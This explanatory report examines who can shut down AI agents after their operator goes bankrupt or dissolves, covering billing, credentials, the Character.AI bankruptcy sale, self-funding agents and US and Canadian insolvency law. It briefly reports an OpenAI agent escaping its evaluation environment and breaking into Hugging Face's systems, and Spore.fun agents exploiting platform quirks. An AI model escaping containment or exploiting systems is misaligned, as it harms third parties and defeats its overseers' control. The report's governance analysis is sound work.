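# Who shuts down AI agents when their operator goes bankrupt or dissolves

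## What does it mean for an AI agent to outlive its operator?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model repeatedly plans a step, carries it out using tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and observes the result, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process claims and buy supplies. An agent's operator is the company that deploys it, pays for it and sets its task.

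An AI agent can keep running after the company that operates it fails. It usually runs on someone else's computers, under accounts and permissions that stay valid until they expire or somebody cancels them, and the people who knew about those accounts may have left months earlier. The agent could therefore go on sending messages, placing orders or moving money for a company that cannot pay its debts or no longer exists. Someone then needs the legal right and technical ability to stop it, and the money to pay for the work. Governments have faced a similar problem for decades with oil wells, mines and nuclear power stations, whose owners sometimes fail before cleaning up the sites.

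### The parts of an agent and who controls them

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe two layers of ordinary software around it. The harness runs a loop that turns the model's output into an action and feeds the outcome back as the next input. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools, files and services, and often to a memory of earlier work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds the written instructions that set the agent's role, the controls that limit what it can access, and the logs that record what it did. To use an outside service, the agent also needs credentials, meaning keys, tokens or certificates that give it access or prove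 on whose behalf it acts. The software runs on a computer, whose owner is called the host.

Take an invented company of twelve people that orders ingredients for restaurants. Every night its agent reads each restaurant's stock levels, compares wholesalers' prices and places orders. The company wrote the harness and the instructions. It pays a model provider for each call to the model and a cloud company for the server. The wholesale accounts belong to the restaurants, which gave the agent tokens to order on their credit. That is already five kinds of party for one fairly dull piece of software, and the division is typical:

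| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the plan and the next action | The model provider; the operator, if it runs its own copy |
| Harness and instructions | Run the loop, set the goal and the limits | The operator, or a supplier that sold it the agent |
| Tools | Carry out actions such as searching, emailing or paying | The company behind each service |
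| Credentials | Let the agent into those services | The operator or customer in whose name they stand, and the service that issued them |
| Memory | Keeps earlier work and customer data | The operator, often on the host's disks |
| Computers | Run the software | The host, usually a cloud company |

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) gives a more complicated example from finance. One agent summarises sensitive employee data for a compliance team, and a second finds supporting documents. The first runs on the company's own code but relies on another firm's model. The second calls a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations. Both run on a cloud provider's machines, so nobody controls all the components.

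Once an operator is gone, the remaining parties each see only part of what its agent is doing. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the operator controls the agent's goals, tools and surrounding software, while the model provider sees only the text going in and out of the model and the account that sent it. The provider can't see what the agent then does in the world. A person receiving unwanted orders from the agent can see them arrive but has no direct way to find the account behind them. An operator that is still functioning can connect the orders to the account.

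The table has exceptions. One company often fills several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which researches models, provides them to others and runs its own chatbot. An operator can also do without a model provider by hosting the model itself. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts an agent that calls a provider's model, which needs little more than a laptop and an internet connection, with a self-hosted agent, which runs its own copy of a model and so needs much more computing power locally. No model provider can shut down a self-hosted agent by closing an account.

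An agent's behaviour after its operator is gone also depends on how much it relied on people day to day. IMDA describes a range of arrangements. Under the strictest, a human reviews and approves every action. Under a looser one, the agent asks for approval only before critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Under the loosest, it never asks, though staff may audit its actions afterwards. If the staff leave, the first agent stalls at its next action, assuming the approval step really does block it. The second continues until it reaches a critical step. The third continues as before, except that nobody reads its logs.

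### Three conditions of a failed firm

When people say a company has "gone bust," they might mean any of three legal conditions, which have very different consequences for an agent.

A company that cannot pay its debts may ask a court for protection while it reorganises, which in the United States happens under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. Creditors must pause collection, the managers usually stay, and the business keeps trading. The restaurant-ordering company in this position still has engineers, pays its hosting provider and answers the phone, so its agent still has an operator. But that operator may own less than it appears to. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, a February 2026 article for insolvency lawyers by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, points out that a company whose product relies on someone else's model often has only a limited contractual right to use it, and that bankruptcy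 does not enlarge that right. The article also notes that there have been few cases. Its one example is Builder.ai, which filed for bankruptcy in 2025 amid allegations that human programmers were doing the work it attributed to AI, so it is a poor guide to what happens when the agents are real.

Liquidation normally means that trading stops. A trustee or liquidator takes over from the managers, gathers the company's property into a bankruptcy estate, sells it and pays the creditors from the proceeds. This person has legal authority but is an outsider who arrives after most of the staff have gone. The company's records determine whether they find out that an agent is still ordering, say, forty kilos of mozzarella every night. IMDA advises companies to issue every agent's identity from one central system, to tie each identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and to remove identities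 no longer needed. Without a register like this, a liquidator may have to reconstruct the list of agents from cloud invoices and card statements.

Dissolution ends the company's existence as a legal person, though its hosting account may still be in its name. It can follow a liquidation, but it can also happen without insolvency proceedings. The owners of a solvent company may decide to close it, and in Britain the registrar can strike a company off for failing to file its accounts. After such a strike-off, perhaps no one ever checks what the company left running. Some legal systems let people sue a dissolved company for a few years, or let a court restore it to the register, but the company has no staff in the meantime.

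A company may pass through all three conditions or go straight to the last, and its agent can stop running before or after the company ceases to exist. A company under court protection might switch its agent off in the first week to save money. If the registrar strikes a company off in March, the agent might keep running until its prepaid credit runs out in June.

### When an agent is orphaned

An orphaned agent is one that can still act when no solvent, identifiable person controls it and is responsible for it.

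An agent is "still able to act" if its software can run and its credentials still work. It need not be doing any harm, or anything at all. An agent whose server the host has wiped is gone. Some cases fall in between. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes hypothetical agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. Such an agent freezes when its digital wallet runs out of funds and starts again when anyone adds more, even decades later. A frozen agent is best thought of as dormant, and it becomes orphaned the moment it can act again.

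"Identifiable" covers the case where an owner may exist but no one can find them. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and handles its own payments. If the record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter would keep coming out.

"Controls it and answers for it" means that the same party must do both. A cloud company can delete a server without being answerable for what the agent on it has done, and a founder might feel answerable for the agent but no longer have the password.

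Under this definition, an agent is orphaned if its operator has dissolved and no buyer or customer has taken it on, but not if its operator is reorganising under court protection. During liquidation, an identifiable person controls the agent but can spend only what is left in the estate. The agent becomes orphaned if that person never discovers it, gives it up or runs out of money.

Two related problems are distinct from this one. The first is an agent that misbehaves while its owner is solvent and present. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from the closed environment in which the company was evaluating it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in its evaluation, but Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was until the two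 investigations were connected. Throughout, however, the agent had an owner with the engineers, money and incentive to stop it, and that owner could pay for the damage. The failures were in containing the agent and then in tracing it to its source.

The second is an agent that someone sets loose on purpose. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, expect that some developers will release agents with their own digital wallets and very little outside control, as open-ended experiments, while making themselves hard to trace. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that lack an accountable principal (whoever an agent acts for) "by design" from those that lack one "by circumstance", for instance because the agent has outlived the person it acted for. The distinction matters for policy because a company that means to stay in business can be made to keep records and set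 money aside before deploying an agent, but someone who wants an ownerless agent will presumably do neither.

Once the owner is gone, though, the two may come to look alike. Hu and Fangting describe two things the principal had been supplying unnoticed, monitoring that would have caught a change in the agent's behaviour and correction that would have reversed it. Their setting is fictional and their blockchain agents are an extreme case. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with a simpler thought experiment, in which an AI system earns enough to pay its own server costs, outlives its owner by years and then causes harm when no responsible person can be found. Most present-day agents are much less self-sufficient. Qu and colleagues call shutting down an ordinary agent "trivial", since ending the process or revoking its credentials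 is enough. That is true, but it assumes that somebody is there to do it.

### Authority, means and money

Shutting down an agent requires authority, which is the legal right to order it to stop. A person who shuts it down without that right may be breaking a contract or destroying someone else's property. Shutdown also requires the practical means, such as the password, the power to revoke a token or close an account, or physical control of the server. Finally, it requires money to pay for the work, which may involve more than stopping the agent. IMDA counts sending messages, making payments and permanently deleting data among an agent's irreversible actions. If the agent is halted between a payment and a delivery, someone has to find out what it had promised and to whom.

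A healthy company has the authority, the means and the money to shut down its own agent, so the question of who holds each rarely comes up. In the restaurant example, they are split among different parties as soon as the company enters liquidation. The liquidator has authority over the company's own accounts. The cloud company can cut off the server within minutes, but it may know only that the customer has paid through the end of the month. The restaurants and wholesalers can cancel the ordering tokens, if they realise that they should. It is unclear whether anyone has money for the cleanup, so the restaurants probably bear the cost of any cheese that spoils.

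Some of this separation exists before the operator fails. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single entity controls the whole supply chain. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that risk management suffers when responsibility is separated from practical control, as it has been where software suppliers shifted the responsibility to their users. For agents that operate across the open internet, Reid and colleagues find that no central party has the standing to enforce a shutdown across different companies' deployments. When the operator fails, the one party that had a reason to maintain the arrangement is gone.

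### Why wells, mines and reactors

Shutting down an AI agent falls due after the customers have stopped paying, at a point in a company's life similar to when cleanup falls due in some older industries. An oil company has to plug a well when it stops producing, a mining company has to restore the land it dug up, and the owner of a nuclear power station has to dismantle a radioactive building. The duty begins when operation starts, but the large bill arrives when the oil, ore or electricity no longer brings in revenue. If the company fails first, the well or pit stays where it is and the cost passes to someone else, often the taxpayer. Regulators in these industries have therefore required money or a third party's guarantee in advance, pursued earlier owners, and set up funds and public bodies to do the work when no owner is left. They have done so for long enough that there is a record of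 which arrangements paid out and which fell short.

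## What keeps an agent running after its operator fails, and has it happened?

An agent can keep running as long as it has a computer to run on, a model to call, working credentials and, if its task involves buying things, money to spend. After the operator fails, hosting and model access usually end within weeks, because the providers bill for them and notice when no one pays, but a credential can last for years because it often costs nothing to keep.

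Most agents therefore probably stop by themselves. The exceptions are mainly agents that someone other than the failed company is paying for, knowingly or not.

### What happens when the bills stop

Cloud companies commonly charge a card each month for the computing a customer has already used. If the charge fails, the cloud company emails reminders to an address that perhaps nobody reads any more, suspends the account after a grace period of days or weeks, and eventually deletes the data. If the customer paid for a year in advance, or is using free start-up credit from the cloud company, its server keeps running until the term or the credit ends.

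Suspension is also reversible. If the liquidator of the restaurant-ordering company pays the overdue hosting bill to recover the accounts, the server and its nightly schedule will start running again. The agent could then resume ordering for restaurants that found another supplier a month ago.

Model providers usually charge by the amount of text the model processes, either from a prepaid balance or on a monthly invoice. When a prepaid balance reaches zero, the provider refuses the next call and the harness has no new action to carry out. If the ordering agent uses $2 of model calls a night and the account holds $300, it can run for five months. Some accounts are topped up automatically from a stored card, so the agent keeps its model access until the card stops working. A liquidator normally contacts the company's bank early on, and the card should stop working soon afterwards. If the company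 lapses without a liquidator, the bank may take longer to find out.

The services that issue an agent's credentials don't check whether the operator has paid its hosting bill, so the credentials don't expire when payment stops. Some tokens expire within an hour, but the agent's software renews them automatically, and some keys have no expiry date. The credentials also remain valid after the agent has stopped, so anyone who later gets hold of an old disk or backup may be able to use them.

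Services can refuse to deal with an agent, and some large American banks have begun to do so. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the biggest now turn away any agent that uses a customer's login. Outside agents can view accounts at these banks but cannot move money on their own. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reported that major banks were finding and removing third-party agents already acting in customers' accounts. These measures limit what an agent whose operator has failed could do with a bank login, but they don't help other businesses, such as a cheese wholesaler that receives a valid token and an order similar to last week's.

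The ordering agent spends the restaurants' credit, so it could still buy thousands of dollars' worth of food even if the company can't pay for its server.

### The case that there is little to shut down

A sceptic can make a good argument that orphaned agents are mostly a non-problem. An agent needs both its computer and its model, so losing either one stops it. The companies that supply them have a commercial reason to cut off customers who don't pay, and their billing systems do it automatically, without anyone needing to know what the agent was doing or that it existed. Unlike an abandoned oil well, which can leak for decades with no supplies at all, an abandoned agent stops when its paid supply of computing ends.

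Failing companies also tend to speed this up. Wages and office leases are slow to cut, but an engineer can cancel a server in an afternoon, so a company short of cash has good reason to cut servers first. An agent that survives can still break without maintenance, because model providers withdraw old versions, certificates expire, and websites change their login pages. An agent may cope with a redesigned page better than a script would, but it can't use a model that its provider has withdrawn.

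If all this is right, making every operator set money aside for shutting down its agents would be expensive and unnecessary, because the agents would stop anyway once the operator's card was declined.

For the ordinary case, an agent on a rented server that calls a commercial model on its operator's own card, the sceptic is probably right. But the argument assumes that the failed operator was the one paying and that a few weeks' delay does no harm. It misses several cases:

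- The agent stops, but too late. If the ordering company serves 40 restaurants, a 30-day grace period allows 1,200 nightly orders.
- A customer hosts the agent. Some suppliers install their software in the customer's own cloud account, and the customer pays for the computing. The supplier's failure then produces no missed payment. The customer is solvent and easy to find, so the agent is not orphaned while somebody there knows about it and takes charge of it. If the supplier did all the maintenance, perhaps nobody does.
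- The bill goes to another person's card. A founder may have opened the account on a personal card in the company's first week and never changed it, or a parent company may pay one cloud invoice for a dozen subsidiaries.
- The agent runs on an open-weight model, meaning one whose maker publishes the trained model for anyone to download. There is no account with a model provider to lapse. If the computer is also a machine the company owned, sitting in a rented office, the only continuing costs may be the electricity and the internet connection.
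- The agent holds its own money, for instance in a cryptocurrency wallet, and pays its bills from that.

The customer-hosted agent is probably the most common of these. It requires no unusual technology and can keep running simply because the customer has lost track of what its supplier installed. A self-funding agent is much rarer but harder to deal with, because it can keep paying its own running costs.

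These exceptions are inferred from how billing and credentials work rather than from recorded accidents. None of the real cases below involves an agent that caused harm after its operator's company failed.

### Character.AI

Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, filed for Chapter 11 protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The service then had roughly 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* Families had sued over children's suicides and self-harm, and the chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating. Adams blamed the bankruptcy on legal costs, the struggle to make a profit, and investors' worries about the lawsuits.

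The service was also very expensive to run. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts computing costs from January to August 2026 at $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month, against monthly revenue of just over $5.3 million. The $300 that would keep the ordering agent running for five months would cover Character.AI's computing for less than two minutes. The lawsuits worsened the company's finances, but Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that its own filings describe the business as unsustainable even without them.

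Character.ai kept running during its Chapter 11 case, although on the sceptic's account a service like this should be among the first to shut down. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that everything still worked and that it would keep billing subscribers. It hoped to find a buyer who would continue the service, and would wind the platform down if none appeared. The existing managers stayed in charge. The court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) calls the company a "debtor-in-possession", which means that it keeps control of its property during the case.

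Disney opened with a $20 million offer for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims, which would have brought in money without giving the chatbots a new operator. In November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid for the service itself. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* that the offer was $10 million and that the company had been formed only a day earlier. On 2 December, Character Technologies named Smirks and Pangs the winner, with a bid worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and the deal covers the platform, the models and 21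 million user accounts. Disney also gets its licence.

As of early December, the sale still needs court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, a second bidder, Immersive Holdings, is entitled to take its place. Accounts belonging to users under 18 will not transfer. State regulators are contesting the deal, and PYMNTS reported in October that 40 state attorneys general had asked the court to attach privacy and safety conditions.

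The service has had managers throughout and, if the court agrees, will pass to new ones without a break. The sale process was designed to keep it running, since a buyer will usually pay more for a working service than for one that has lost its users. Companies early in bankruptcy may therefore be under pressure to leave their AI systems on. That is convenient for customers, but concerning if a system is part of the company's trouble, as the lawsuits and investigations allege this one was.

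The case only partly shows what would happen to agents. A chatbot mostly responds when someone writes to it, whereas the ordering agent acts every night whether or not anyone is there. Switching off a chatbot may upset its users, but switching off the ordering agent could leave a wholesaler with a half-completed purchase. Character Technologies also had its own models to sell, so its service did not depend on an outside model provider the way many agents do.

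Character.AI also had a famous brand and 21 million accounts, which can attract rival bidders even when a company loses money every month. A company of twelve people with 40 restaurant clients may attract no bidders, so its agents are more likely to end up with nobody in charge. If Character.AI had found no buyer, its wind-down would have been a better test of how an AI company turns its systems off when it is nearly out of cash.

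### Agents with their own money

Spore.fun, a project that started in 2024, has agents that pay their own running costs. According to Hu and Fangting, each agent has a cryptocurrency wallet and social-media accounts, and raises money by issuing tokens, which are digital coins that people can trade. Agents can also produce successor agents. The agents run on a blockchain secured by trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer's processor. An agent can keep the keys to its wallet there, and even the person who launched it cannot extract them.

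A Spore.fun agent can keep paying its bills after its operator goes bankrupt, because the money comes from strangers who buy its tokens. An earlier study cited by Hu and Fangting found that some of these agents survived and others went extinct under market pressure, presumably because they could no longer cover their costs. Running out of money does stop such agents, then, but when that happens doesn't depend on whether their operator is solvent. The study also recorded agents exploiting quirks of the platforms they used, which is a reason to have someone monitor them. Spore.fun shows that agents can fund themselves, but it is not an example of agents that kept running after the company behind them failed.

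In May 2026 ClawBank, a small project that builds financial services for AI agents, made the stronger claim that its agent "Manfred" had formed a company. JBizNews traces the announcement to a post on X on 1 May. In it, ClawBank said that Manfred had acted without any direct instruction and cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. ClawBank also said that Manfred had a federal tax number, an insured bank account and a wallet that could handle more than 30 cryptocurrencies. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from the blockchain infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz, says more emphatically, "No human signed the founding documents."

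That is hard to reconcile with the rules. Anyone who applies for a US federal tax number must name a responsible party, and the IRS's guidance, *Responsible parties and nominees*, requires that party to be a person, not an entity, with an exception only for government bodies. The application therefore either named a human or was inaccurate. BlockEden.xyz makes the same point later in its post and adds that banks must collect identity documents for the people who own a business account. Claw Times, quoting a statement that ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, emailed to the news site CoinDesk, reports that no US statute explicitly forbids an agent from forming a company, provided that a human co-signs the initial filing.

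The bank account's original holder is also unclear. BlockEden.xyz describes the account as being in the new company's name, but JBizNews notes that a manifesto published under Manfred's name mentioned a bank account before the Ohio registration. If it was the same account, it was presumably opened in someone else's name.

The reports also all rely on the same source, statements by ClawBank and Conder. da Costa's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* describes the achievement as something its developers claim. A state registration can show that Aineko LLC exists, but not whether a person or a program filled in the form, or on whose instructions.

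Meow, a start-up in San Francisco, offers a comparable service. According to the Miami Herald, it lets an agent form a company, obtain a tax number, open a bank account, issue cards and send payments, all from one typed instruction. But Meow's guide to the process, *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, describes the identity check as "the one step that requires a human, by design". Something similar most likely happened in the Manfred story, with software doing the paperwork and a person's name on file with the tax agency and the bank.

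If so, Manfred is less novel than the headlines suggested, and its company would be easier to trace than a Spore.fun agent because an investigator could ask the bank whose documents it holds. But the person named in those documents may not be paying attention now, or in three years.

The arrangement could still keep an agent from shutting down by default when its operator fails. Aineko LLC is legally separate from ClawBank, so if ClawBank closed, the company could remain on the Ohio register with its bank account and wallet. The software would still run on somebody else's computers, but the company could pay the host from its own account. ClawBank says that other agents on its system can also launch companies. In May it planned to give Manfred full trading abilities by the end of that month, which would let the agent earn or lose money. An agent of this kind that earns less than it costs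 to run depends on money people have paid in, and it stops when that money runs out.

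## Who controls the agent in bankruptcy and after dissolution?

In a US liquidation, the trustee has the legal authority to stop a failed company's agent, run it temporarily, sell it or abandon it. An abandoned agent goes back to a company with no staff or money. After dissolution, somebody may still legally own the agent, but usually nobody has a duty to look for it.

Courts in the United States and Canada have sometimes made a bankrupt company deal with a dangerous site before paying its creditors. Each ruling relied on existing laws that imposed a safety or clean-up duty, so these rulings are of little help with an agent that no statute requires anyone to shut down.

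### What the trustee takes over

If the restaurant-ordering company files for liquidation under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, its agent enters the bankruptcy estate as separate assets. The estate gets the copyright in the harness and instructions, the stored data, any prepaid balances, and the contracts with the cloud company and the model provider. It doesn't get the model, and the restaurants can presumably still withdraw their ordering tokens.

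The trustee can switch the agent off on the first day but needs permission to keep it on, because a Chapter 7 trustee may run the business only if the court authorises it, and only for a limited period. An agent that places its usual orders the night after the filing is arguably trading without the court's permission, even if the trustee does not know the agent exists. A trustee who runs the business must also obey the state laws that would bind any other owner.

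To keep the agent running for long, the trustee needs the service contracts it depends on. The trustee can "assume" a contract, which means keeping it and paying what is overdue, or reject it. In Chapter 7, such a contract normally counts as rejected if the trustee doesn't assume it within 60 days. The provider can then stop the service and claim damages alongside the other creditors.

A bankrupt company may have trouble keeping, or "assuming", its contract for access to an AI model. Chafetz and colleagues explain that the law may forbid transferring such a contract without the provider's consent, and that courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can keep one for itself. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, doesn't let the company keep the contract if a transfer would need consent, even if nobody plans a transfer. The First Circuit, in New England,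 lets the company keep it if the provider still gets what it bargained for. The Southern District of New York lets the existing managers keep the contract but not a trustee. Under the New York approach, an agent could lose its right to use the model on the day a trustee replaces the managers, though the provider would still have to notice and cut off access.

A sale can only transfer what the estate owns. Character.AI had its own models and millions of accounts to offer, but a buyer of the ordering agent would get only some code and a customer list, and would need its own model account and new tokens from 40 restaurants. Someone might pay a few thousand dollars for that, but quite possibly nobody would.

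If the trustee can't sell the agent, they can abandon it. The Bankruptcy Code allows this, after notice and a hearing, for property that is burdensome or of little value to the estate. JD Supra's *A Bankruptcy Trustee’s Power to Abandon* explains that ownership then reverts to the debtor. Abandonment therefore takes the agent from the trustee, the one person with clear authority over it, and returns it to a company that usually has no employees left after Chapter 7 and generally dissolves soon afterwards.

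If the company listed the agent among its assets but the trustee never dealt with it, the agent counts as abandoned when the case closes. If nobody listed it, it remains in the estate even though the trustee has stopped working on the case. Someone could ask the court to reopen the case, but they would have to know about the agent.

### What the automatic stay stops

A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts lawsuits, debt collection and attempts to take control of the estate's property. The stay protects the company's assets while the trustee sorts them out, but it may also keep a harmful agent running. The hosting contract is probably estate property, so a cloud company that closes the account over an unpaid bill risks breaching the stay. A cautious lawyer would tell it to ask the court first. The restaurants probably face less legal risk if they cancel their own tokens.

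Government bodies can continue to enforce their "police and regulatory power" during a bankruptcy, under what legislative notes in the U.S. Code describe as a narrow exception for protecting public health and safety. According to Gatti (2024), courts generally let an action proceed if it carries out public policy and halt it if it serves the government's own financial interest.

The bankruptcy of Black Diamond Energy, which operated oil and gas wells, helps show when the exception applies. Wyoming's oil and gas commission had fined the company for not meeting its reporting and payment obligations. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that in November 2024 the bankruptcy court treated the fine as damages for a past wrong, so the exception didn't apply. A federal district court considered the exception in the same bankruptcy in 2025. Kotler and Heaton (2026), in *Stay Doesn’t Shield Debtor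 from Safety-Driven Enforcement Actions*, present that ruling as leaving safety enforcement outside the stay.

A state attorney general would have a good case for the exception when asking a court to stop an agent from sending fraudulent invoices, but a much weaker one when trying to collect a penalty for last month's invoices. Private groups can't use the exception. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator* lists rulings that denied it to an environmental group and to the securities industry's self-regulatory bodies, so courts would presumably also deny it to an AI-safety charity or an industry association. The same list includes two rulings against states enforcing financial responsibility laws, so a regulator who waits until the bankruptcy filing to demand security from an operator may be too late.

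### Does a safety duty survive insolvency?

The exception lets a regulator bring a case, but it doesn't settle whether the estate has to spend money on safety when that leaves less for creditors. Three decisions about polluted land and oil wells come closest to answering that question.

*Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a hazardous waste site in Hamilton, Ohio. William Kovacs was the chief executive of Chem-Dyne, one of the companies that ran the site. Ohio sued over polluted water and dead fish, and in 1979 Kovacs signed a settlement that required the defendants to stop polluting, bring no more industrial waste to the site, remove specified wastes and pay the state $75,000. When they didn't comply, Ohio had a state court appoint a receiver, who took over the site and the defendants' assets to do the clean-up. Kovacs filed for personal bankruptcy before the receiver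 had finished, and the state sought his future income.

The Court unanimously held that the clean-up duty had become a debt that Kovacs's bankruptcy could discharge. The receiver had taken the site away from him, so he could no longer clean it up himself, and Ohio now wanted only money from him. But the Court did not hold that bankruptcy cancels an order against further pollution, and it stressed that anyone in possession of the site must still obey the state's environmental laws.

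Under *Kovacs*, an order to stop an agent differs from an order to repair the harm it has done. An order to stop placing purchases resembles the order to bring no more waste, and complying might take the trustee an hour. An order to trace six weeks of unwanted purchases and compensate everybody would probably become an ordinary claim, paid at whatever rate the estate can manage. So the duty to stop the agent is more likely to survive than the duty to repair the harm. Even the duty to stop it needs a basis in existing law. A court could order a trustee to stop an agent that is committing fraud, but *Kovacs* doesn't create a duty to switch off an agent merely because nobody is watching it.

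An order to stop an agent would be harder for a reorganising company to discharge in bankruptcy if the law entitled the regulator only to have the agent stopped, and not to accept money instead. In a case about the oil company Apex, the Seventh Circuit held that a clean-up order had survived the bankruptcy of Apex's predecessor. ABI's *RCRA Clean-Up Injunction Is Not Dischargeable in Bankruptcy* explains that the statute entitled the government to the clean-up but not to payment in its place. Such wording would help less in a liquidation, because the company usually ceases to exist. Justice O'Connor pointed out in *Kovacs* that a state's only recourse may then be a claim against the company's remaining assets.

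A year later, in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court addressed abandonment directly. Quanta Resources processed waste oil at two sites. In New Jersey it had accepted more than 400,000 gallons of oil contaminated with PCBs, which are highly toxic and can cause cancer. In New York it had stored another 70,000 gallons in leaking containers. The New York property was worth less than its mortgages, so the trustee abandoned it, removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York spent about $2.5 million on decontamination. The trustee then abandoned the oil in New Jersey too.

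The Court ruled five to four that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". Before allowing an abandonment, a bankruptcy court must set conditions that adequately protect the public. In a footnote, the majority called this exception narrow, limiting it to laws aimed at "imminent and identifiable harm" and excluding speculative future violations.

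An orphaned agent would rarely meet that test. If the ordering agent goes on buying cheese, it threatens the restaurants' finances, not anyone's health. An agent that adjusts medicine doses or controls a chemical plant might qualify if a state safety law already covers the activity. Most unattended agents are dangerous because they might do harm later, and the footnote excludes that kind of danger. *Midlantic* also requires a state law that the abandonment would violate, so without one the trustee can abandon the agent.

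Justice Rehnquist's dissent may suit agents better than the majority's rule. He thought it would almost always be enough for the trustee to notify the authorities before abandoning a site, so they could step in. He also left room for a much narrower exception, where abandonment would create a genuine emergency that the trustee is "uniquely able to guard against". His example, taken from the federal government's brief, was dynamite on a furnace in a school basement. A city can send its own guards to an oil depot, but a trustee who holds the only working password to an agent may be the only person able to stop it in time. Notice would also cost the estate little, though it isn't obvious which authority should receive it.

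Canada has gone further. In *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada considered Redwater, an Alberta oil and gas company that went bankrupt in 2015 with more than a hundred wells, pipelines and facilities. Most of the wells were dry, and dismantling them would have cost millions more than they were worth. The trustee wanted to disown the dry wells, sell the productive ones and pay the creditors. Alberta's energy regulator ordered the trustee to dismantle the disowned sites.

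The trustee argued that federal bankruptcy law let it avoid the clean-up, and that the regulator's orders were claims to be ranked with those of other creditors. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed them by five votes to two. Osler's *Supreme Court of Canada decision in Redwater* explains that the federal provision the trustee relied on was meant to protect trustees from having to pay environmental costs personally. It didn't release the estate. The regulator wasn't a creditor, because it was enforcing duties owed to the public and to nearby landowners. The money from selling Redwater's assets therefore had to go to the clean-up before any creditor was paid.

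This is the most protective of the three decisions, but it depends heavily on Alberta's licensing system, under which oil companies accept end-of-life duties from the start and can't transfer a licence without the regulator's approval. Bennett Jones' *Redwater Reigns* reports that Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal, when it later applied *Redwater* there, noted that the two provinces' systems were nearly identical. The ordering company never accepted a licence duty to retire its agent, so a court would have no such duty to put ahead of the creditors. Contractual promises to customers would most likely rank as ordinary debts.

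*Redwater* also worked because the estate had assets to sell. A small software company's estate may hold so little of value that being first in line won't pay for much. There may also be a way round the ruling. *The Mess We're In* (Schaaf, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a warning by the law professor Anna Lund about reverse vesting orders, in which a court lets a buyer take a company's valuable assets while its unwanted liabilities go into a leftover shell. Canadian courts have not so far used these orders to shed environmental duties. An AI company's buyer could try something similar by keeping the profitable product and leaving the old agents in the shell.

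### After the company is dissolved

Dissolution in the United States rarely ends a company's affairs immediately. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, a dissolved corporation continues for three years, or longer if a court orders it, so that it can bring and defend lawsuits, sell its property and pay its debts. It can't carry on its old business, so an agent that keeps taking orders during that period is doing something its owner no longer has the power to do. The rule doesn't stop the software, though, and a wholesaler won't check the Delaware register before delivering an order.

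A creditor, or anyone else with good cause, can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to appoint a receiver for a dissolved corporation. The receiver would have roughly the authority that a bankruptcy trustee had. This is probably the best legal route for a restaurant that discovers the agent a year later, but it would require paying lawyers, and the restaurant could mostly solve the problem by cancelling its token.

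A limited liability company formed to hold an agent's bank account might continue for some time with no human owner. Many small American firms use this flexible form, whose owners are called members, and Fagan discusses what happens when the last member leaves. Under a model statute for the states, the company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, though it isn't certain that this default is mandatory. New York's statute allows 180 days or whatever other period the company's own agreement sets. Fagan thinks existing law probably prohibits memberless companies from lasting, but the question is unsettled.

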